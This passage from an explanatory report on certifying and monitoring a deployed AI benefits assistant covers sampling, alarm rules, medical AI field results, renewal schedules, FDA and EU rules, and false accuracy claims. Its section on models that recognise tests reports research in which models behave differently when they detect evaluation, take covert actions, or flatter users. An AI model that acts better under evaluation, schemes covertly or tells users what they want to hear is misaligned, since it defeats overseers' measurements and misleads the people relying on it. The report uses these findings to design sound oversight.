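Asking for consent protects users but can bias the sample. Suppose 60% of users agree to let experts read their conversations, and the assistant answers 92% of their questions correctly. The other 40% have more complicated problems that they would rather keep private, and the assistant answers 82% of their questions correctly. The measured accuracy would be 92%, but the true accuracy would be 88%. The office could at least compare the two groups' topics and languages, if the law allows it to count these without reading the conversations.

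### When to raise an alarm

A certifier who looks at new grades every week needs an alarm rule that allows for repeated looks, as the sequential tests for model changes do. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a rule with prediction-powered estimates. The method calculates an upper limit for the error rate before release and a lower limit for the average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when the lower limit since release exceeds the upper limit from before release by more than a chosen tolerance. The total chance of a false alarm stays below a set level, however long the monitoring lasts and however good or bad the AI grader is.

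In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model with one human label and 15 AI labels at each step. After step 200, they switched to questions that a larger model had failed. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Monitoring with both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using human labels alone, so the AI labels cut the delay by only about an eighth. With a better AI grader, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a certifier who wanted 5% would have to wait longer.

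Averaging over the whole time since release also makes the method slow to detect late changes. If the assistant is 92% accurate for 26 weeks and then drops to 87.5%, the average stays above 90% for almost 21 more weeks. The certifier should also look at recent months separately, or restart the average at set dates.

### Hospital software that did worse in use

Medicine has the best field evidence on how well a developer's figures hold up. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, also supplies models that predict which patients are at risk. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of how these models performed in hospitals and clinics. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one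 who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Combined figure in use | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 922,754 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 217,885 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 93,863 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 145,595 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 542,983 |

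The sepsis model's results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across 11 sites, so a single average would have misled many hospitals. In one study, 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, and it missed two thirds of all patients with sepsis. But the deterioration model did about as well as Epic had reported, so performance doesn't always fall.

A change in the patients doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Wong and colleagues suggest that Epic's choice of outcome labels and the sepsis model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor may have contributed. A model that relies on antibiotic orders partly detects what doctors already suspect. The original figures may therefore have been too high, in which case monitoring would reveal a bad test instead of a change in use.

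Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In Wong and colleagues' study, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, better than the old version at every site and roughly in line with Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. But when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so one hospital's threshold could work badly at another. Sepsis was rarest at the site with the best AUROC, so that site did not have the most reliable alarms. A benefits office that adopts the assistant from another office should likewise test it on its own questions.

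### Correct answers that people didn't get or use

Language models can fail in use even when the questions cover the same subject as the test. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the participants would normally use at home.

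Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models recommended the right level of care 56.3% of the time on their own. People using them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people gave only part of the information in their first message. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, many people left it out of their final answer.

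Existing tests didn't predict these failures. Scores on related medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with people's results, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to human results below 20%. When another language model played the patient, results were better than with real people and only weakly related to theirs. The participants weren't ill and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current products. But if users leave out relevant facts, a newer model still has to ask for them before it can use them.

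*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes this gap to the assumption that users send one complete question and follow the advice perfectly. For the benefits assistant, the experts should therefore read the whole conversation, not just the last reply. A follow-up survey of a few hundred users could cover what they understood and did, because a conversation log can't show whether somebody sent the right form.

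Such evidence is rare and often out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found 11,628 relevant publications since 2023, of which only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Among the randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a discontinued family, and half didn't specify the version well enough to identify it. Trials of current model families were no further behind than other studies, so the lag seems to depend more on the choice of model than on the time a trial takes. An office that wants evidence about the version it uses will usually have to collect it.

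### Monitoring abilities instead of tasks

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring for organisations that use one model for many jobs. These organisations would group jobs by a shared ability, such as summarising or translating, and check each group together rather than each job separately. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write three kinds of summary. Each kind occasionally leaves something out, but the hospital has to combine the reports on all three to see that this happens when the input is too long.

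Pooling helps because rare errors are hard to detect in small samples. Suppose a benefits office uses the same model to answer questions, summarise letters and explain decisions, and checks 300 outputs of each kind every month. If the share of outputs that leave out an exception rises from 2% to 4% in all three jobs, each job's monthly errors rise from 6 to 12, which could easily be chance. The pooled total rises from 18 to 36, which is unlikely to be chance.

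Kellogg and colleagues argue that older medical models inevitably get worse as patients change, but that nobody can assume this of language models, because developers didn't train them for one task in one population. This is reasonable, but the mix of questions still needs watching. The benefits assistant's overall score falls from 92% to 87.5% when the mix changes, though it gets no worse at any type of question. Pooling results across jobs can also hide a fault in one of them, such as wrong appeal deadlines. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring, that their list of abilities is probably incomplete, and that somebody still has to set the alarm thresholds.

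They also suggest having AI graders screen all outputs and people review the flagged ones. This is an efficient way to find faults to fix, but the office would still need a random sample to estimate how common faults are.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and programming tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which came from tests. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The study did not measure whether models recognise tests unprompted or behave differently when they do.

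*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that internal signs of test recognition appeared on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

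Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. But in Kaplan's experiments, drift was no greater or smaller on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. He did not study models that deliberately hide their behaviour.

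Rerunning the same test can't reveal such a difference, because every run measures only what the model does in the test. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in real use. A thousand more runs would only measure the 5% more precisely. Mixing ordinary situations into the test doesn't help either if the certifier reports only the average. In an equal mix, a model that behaves well in every test situation and in no ordinary one averages 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

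For the benefits assistant, the monthly sample avoids this problem because it measures real use directly. Suppose the reweighted test score is 87.5% but the experts' corrected estimate is 83%. The change in mix doesn't explain the remaining 4.5 points. The certifier can put the same real questions to the assistant in the test's usual format, without personal details, and have experts grade both sets of replies without knowing which is which. If the assistant does better in the test format, the setting affects its answers. If it does equally badly, the real questions are probably harder than the test items of the same kind.

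A better result in the test format wouldn't prove that the assistant had recognised a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Measured sycophancy differed by 24 points depending on whether the user phrased the message as a question. People often write "I don't have to report this job, do I?", and a test made of neutral questions would miss the effect, whatever its cause. The remedy is to add test items worded the way people write.

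Sampling real use works less well for dangerous behaviour that ordinary users rarely prompt. A month of benefits questions may never give the assistant occasion to conceal something or exceed its permissions, so a clean sample is weak evidence of what it would do if the occasion arose. If a situation occurs only in tests, Vishwarupe and colleagues would classify a claim about real use as undetermined.

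## Renewing, suspending and withdrawing a certificate

The certificate should include a schedule of actions and deadlines for responding to monthly results, such as a sample that puts the assistant's accuracy at 87.6%. That result is of little use if nobody has agreed what to do about it. The maker will want another month of data, and the benefits office won't want to admit that it bought a faulty product.

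### A schedule for the benefits assistant

The certifier tested the assistant from 11 to 15 January 2027. The rest of its schedule could look like this:

| Event | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks have passed since the test | The certificate expires unless the assistant has passed a new test | 16 July 2027; the new test starts by early June |
| The maker wants to use a new checkpoint | The certifier runs the full test | Before the public gets the new version |
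| The weekly comparison with the January version raises an alarm, or a monthly estimate is below 90% | The certifier investigates, and experts grade another 500 replies | A finding within 15 working days |
| The whole 95% interval is below 90%, or the investigation misses its deadline | The certifier suspends the certificate | The same day |
| The assistant gives wrong appeal deadlines | The certifier suspends the certificate, and the office blocks answers about deadlines | Within 24 hours |
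| The certifier has suspended the certificate | The certifier and the office publish a notice on the certificate's web page and in the app | Within 2 days |
| The maker hasn't repaired the fault and passed a retest, or it hid a change | The certifier withdraws the certificate | After 6 weeks; at once if the maker hid a change |

The maker had to prove its claim in January, but the suspension rule puts the burden of proof on the certifier. If the certifier instead required the whole interval to stay above 90% every month, an assistant with a true accuracy of 92% would fail in about half of all months, given the standard error of 1.06 points calculated earlier. Under the rule in the table, the same assistant would almost never lose its certificate by chance, and it would trigger an unnecessary investigation in about 3% of months.

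Because of this leniency, a slightly substandard assistant can keep its certificate for a long time. If its true accuracy is 89%, the monthly interval falls entirely below 90% only about 15% of the time, so it has more than a one-in-three chance of passing six months of these checks. The extra grading after an alarm would improve the odds of catching it, but the fixed expiry date is the final safeguard, because the maker then has to prove 90% accuracy again.

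The office can keep using the assistant while its certificate is suspended. At 87.5% accuracy, the assistant gives 1,250 wrong answers to 10,000 questions a week. The office's phone staff, who are right 80% of the time, would give 2,000. The office should therefore usually keep the assistant running with a warning while the maker repairs it. Questions about appeal deadlines should go to staff instead, because those mistakes can't be undone and staff can look up the date.

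Somebody needs the authority to make these decisions quickly. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) lists three powers that a hospital should assign before it uses an AI device: overriding the device on the spot, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. In the benefits case, any supervisor could override the system, and the head of the office could suspend it. The certifier should have to agree before the system answers deadline questions again, because the office and the maker both want the service back.

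The public notice should give the certified figure, the latest estimate and the date when the problem probably began. If the assistant gave wrong deadlines, the office should also contact the people who received them, where its records allow. The certificate's page should stay online after a withdrawal so that another office considering the same product can tell that the certificate was withdrawn and not that it never existed.

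### How often to retest

Renewal on fixed dates is easy to plan and hard to evade, but if the only check comes every 26 weeks, a change that happens at a random time goes unnoticed for 13 weeks on average. Renewal after particular events catches changes sooner when someone notices the event. A new checkpoint is easy to notice if the maker is honest, but a hosting company's unannounced update may be hard to notice, and a gradual rise in questions about appeals has no single event to trigger renewal. Event-based renewal also gives the maker a reason to postpone useful improvements, because each one requires a new test.

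Paragon Health Institute (2025), an American policy group, proposes two checks for medical AI. Manufacturers would periodically rerun existing test data to check that a device is stable, and registries would pool results from health systems and flag bad trends. These duties would apply only to devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. The scheme is cheap, and the registries could catch changes in the patient population that rerunning old test data would miss.

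How long the fixed interval should be is a harder question. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let a test cost C, let harmful changes that escape other checks arrive at a rate of r per week, and let each one do damage worth h per week until the next test. With T weeks between tests, the average weekly cost is

C / T + r × h × T / 2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C / (r × h)).

Suppose a test costs $20,000, one such change occurs every two years, and it adds 200 wrong answers a week that cost people $20 each. The best interval between tests is about 32 weeks. If such a change occurred every eight years instead, the best interval would be about 64 weeks. If it occurred every two years but each wrong answer cost $80, the best interval would be about 16 weeks.

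Nobody has good figures to put into this formula. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the changes they detected made answers worse, and Fan and colleagues studied only small open models. The 26-week interval for the benefits assistant was chosen for convenience, because the maker usually replaces its model that often. After a few renewals, the certifier could adjust the interval using its own record of faults.

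### What NIST's workshops found

The best survey of these problems, NIST's March 2026 report AI 800-4, also does not specify the interval. For the report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers and sorted all the material into six kinds of monitoring. The examples here are for the benefits assistant.

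| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of correct answers |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Replies that stop halfway |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether users understand the advice |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to extract other people's details |
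| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Whether the office deletes conversations on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether fewer eligible people apply |

A certificate for accuracy covers only the first kind. Renewing it would be no evidence that the assistant is secure, for example.

Several obstacles in the report affect renewal. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline before release, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. A precise claim provides both the baseline and the thresholds. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and others asked who was responsible for repairs. A monthly accuracy figure can also look fine because some effects take a long time to appear. For example, an applicant may learn only months later that the office refused their claim because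 of a missing form.

Money is another obstacle to monitoring. Participants said that companies won't build it unless customers want it, and that organisations may skip it because of the cost. A certificate that expires unless the maker supplies monitoring data would give the maker a reason to pay for monitoring.

Participants asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and whether dates or events should determine when evaluations happen. Rao and colleagues also quote a paper on the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation and when evaluations should stop. Evaluations for a certificate can stop when nobody uses the product any more, but not merely because the maker has released a better one, since some offices may keep the old version for years.

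The report doesn't show how common each problem is. Its remarks come from discussion notes, and its literature review ended in June 2025, before many of the newer monitoring methods appeared. The report is most useful as a list of questions to answer when setting a schedule.

### Approving changes in advance

If any change ended the certificate, correcting a spelling mistake in the standing instructions would require a $20,000 test. FDA deals with a similar problem in medical devices through the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts:

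1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining a model on scans from a new type of scanner. Each has to be something the manufacturer can test, and the device has to keep its intended use.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. If the new version misses one, the manufacturer doesn't release it.
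3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of leaving the device alone, and considers how several changes might interact.

Suppose the plan covers retraining on the new scanner's images and requires the device to still detect at least 90% of tumours. The manufacturer can release a retrained version to hospitals without a new application if it detects 93% and meets the other pass marks, but not if it detects 88%. Looking for fractures as well would be a new use outside the plan. Under the ordinary rules, a change that the plan doesn't mention needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changes to the plan itself generally need FDA's review too.

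The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but the plans have a basis in a 2022 law. Under that law, a competitor, or the same manufacturer with a new product, may use only the originally cleared version as a predicate, not one changed under a plan. This prevents a series of small declines from becoming the new standard.

The benefits assistant could have a plan like this:

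| Change | Test | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New official documents after a change in the law | Experts update the answer key and grade 100 questions about the new rule | Continues, with the date in the change log |
| Edits to the standing instructions | The new and January versions answer the same 2,000 questions; accuracy may fall by no more than 1.5 points, at 95% confidence | Continues, with the new version number |
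| A new checkpoint | The certifier runs the full test in both languages | A new certificate with a new expiry date |
| A third language, or filing applications for people | Outside the plan | The maker needs a new claim |

The second row always compares against the January version, for the same reason that US law fixes the predicate. If 5% of results differ between two equally accurate versions, the standard error is √(0.05 / 2,000), or 0.5 points, and a harmless edit passes about 91% of the time. Grading 2,000 new replies still costs $20,000, so the maker should collect small edits and test them together. An urgent repair, such as removing a wrong deadline, shouldn't have to wait, so the maker could release it at once and submit it for testing within a week.

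Change plans work best for changes that the manufacturer controls. The assistant's maker can't describe in advance what the underlying model's developer will change, and FDA's 2026 discussion paper raises the same difficulty for medical devices. The plan can still specify which test any new checkpoint must pass. Another weakness is that device manufacturers normally run the tests themselves and release the update without FDA seeing the results first. For the assistant, the certifier should choose the questions and oversee the grading.

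### Monitoring duties in the European Union

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use the system. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, and must include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation.

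Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their main requirements. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 72 is in a different chapter and isn't on the list of postponed provisions, so the general date still applies to it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for AI in regulated products.

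The duty probably has little practical force yet, because a provider can hardly check a system against requirements that don't apply until December 2027. The rules that say which systems are high-risk don't apply yet either. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore avoid the duties by leaving an old model in place, even if a newer one would be more accurate.

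The Omnibus also dropped the planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. Providers still need a plan, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, but the European Commission will publish only guidance and a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. This lets a small company write a plan that fits its product, but makes plans harder to compare. Article 72 itself sets no accuracy threshold or retesting interval.

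Whether the benefits assistant would count as high-risk in Europe depends on its use. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that explains the rules to applicants may not be covered, but one whose answers staff use to decide applications probably would be.

Under the amended Act, when a company under investigation promises to change its practices, the EU's AI Office can make the promise binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its promise, or if the company gave incomplete or misleading information. A certifier could withdraw certificates on the same three grounds. The third is especially important, because a certificate based on a false account of the training data was never sound, even if the assistant still scores 92%.

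### The FDA's contract with ECRI

In the United States, the FDA has hired ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, to find out how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the contract at a conference in November, where he said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the method. He gave no contract value or timetable.

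*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of US hospitals will advise on the monitoring. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, then publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluations. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If data collection starts only after that, a full year of results won't be available before spring 2028.

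ECRI also collects reports of individual problems, and in August 2026 it extended its reporting network to AI tools. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with each submitter. Reports can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, but they can't give an error rate, because ECRI doesn't know how many uses went well or how many faults went unreported. Data from whole hospitals could provide the missing information.

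The contract doesn't give ECRI the power to take a device off the market, and Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure, not enforcement. The project's value for renewals will depend on whether the dashboards name the device and version and whether the FDA acts on a bad result. Several benefits offices that use the same assistant could set up something similar by pooling their monthly samples. Six offices with 500 expert grades each would have 3,000, enough to examine Spanish or appeals separately.

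### When to revise or retire the benchmark

Sometimes the test itself is out of date. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan and colleagues introduced in January 2025, has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time scored about 8%, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as scores rise. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, checked a sample of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. A later review for the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, put the figure for a similar subset at about 18%. When models scored 8%, such errors hardly affected the ranking. If 15% of all the answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly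 would score only about 85%, and errors in the key would account for much of the gap between 74% and a perfect score. The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

Saturation matters less for a certificate than for a leaderboard. If every assistant on the market scored 98% on the benefits test, the test couldn't rank them, but it could still show that each one exceeds 90%. The certifier should replace the test only if real questions have become harder or buyers need a higher threshold.

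Wrong answers and leaks are more serious. The assistant got 1,840 of 2,000 questions right in January and needed 1,823. If a later review finds that 18 of the answers marked correct were wrong, and that none of those marked wrong were correct, the score falls to 1,822 and the assistant never passed. The certifier should recalculate the result after every correction and suspend the certificate if the new total is too low. It should retire any leaked question at once, and retire the whole set if the assistant does clearly better on old questions than on fresh ones of equal difficulty.

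Scores on a new test can't be compared with scores on the old one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the original exam, but these scores don't show which model is better because both the questions and the test conditions differ.

To link two tests, the certifier has to run the same models on both. Suppose the archived January version of the assistant scores 92% on the old benefits test and 89% on the new one. If each test has 2,000 questions, the new one is harder by 3 points, give or take 1.8. A later version that scores 90% on the new test would have scored about 93% on the old one.

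Adding 3 points works only near the scores used to make the link. A model that scores 50% on the new test could score much more than 3 points higher on the old one, because it has far more room to improve. Statisticians often compare odds instead. The January version's odds of a correct answer are 11.5 to 1 on the old test (92 / 8) and 8.1 to 1 on the new one (89 / 11), a ratio of 1.42. Multiplying the weaker model's odds of 1 to 1 by 1.42 gives an old-test score of about 59%, compared with 53% from adding 3 points. For a model that scores 90% on the new test, the two methods agree to within half a point. Running several models of different strengths on both tests would show which method fits better.

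The certifier should use the link between the old and new tests to track progress, not to excuse a failure. If the new questions are harder because people now ask harder questions, an assistant that gets 89% of them right no longer meets a claim of 90%, even if it would have passed the old test.

### False claims without a certificate

Companies can face consequences for false accuracy claims even if nobody certified those claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that this figure was probably inaccurate. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data.

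To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, experts would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Grading them would cost $3 million at the rate assumed for the benefits assistant.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must either explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

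Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, which is close to chance. Workado had said that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC the tool was trained to work well only on academic writing. Stating the intended users and the test set alongside the accuracy figure would have exposed the mismatch.

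The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of such tools unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The company must keep that evidence, email customers about the order and report to the FTC on its compliance.

Both cases began after customers had bought the products, and neither government set a minimum accuracy for the product. The authorities also had to establish what the company's percentage meant before they could challenge it. If the maker of the benefits assistant kept advertising 92% after its certificate was suspended, an investigator would already have the definition of that figure, the test results and the date the maker learned the figure was no longer true.
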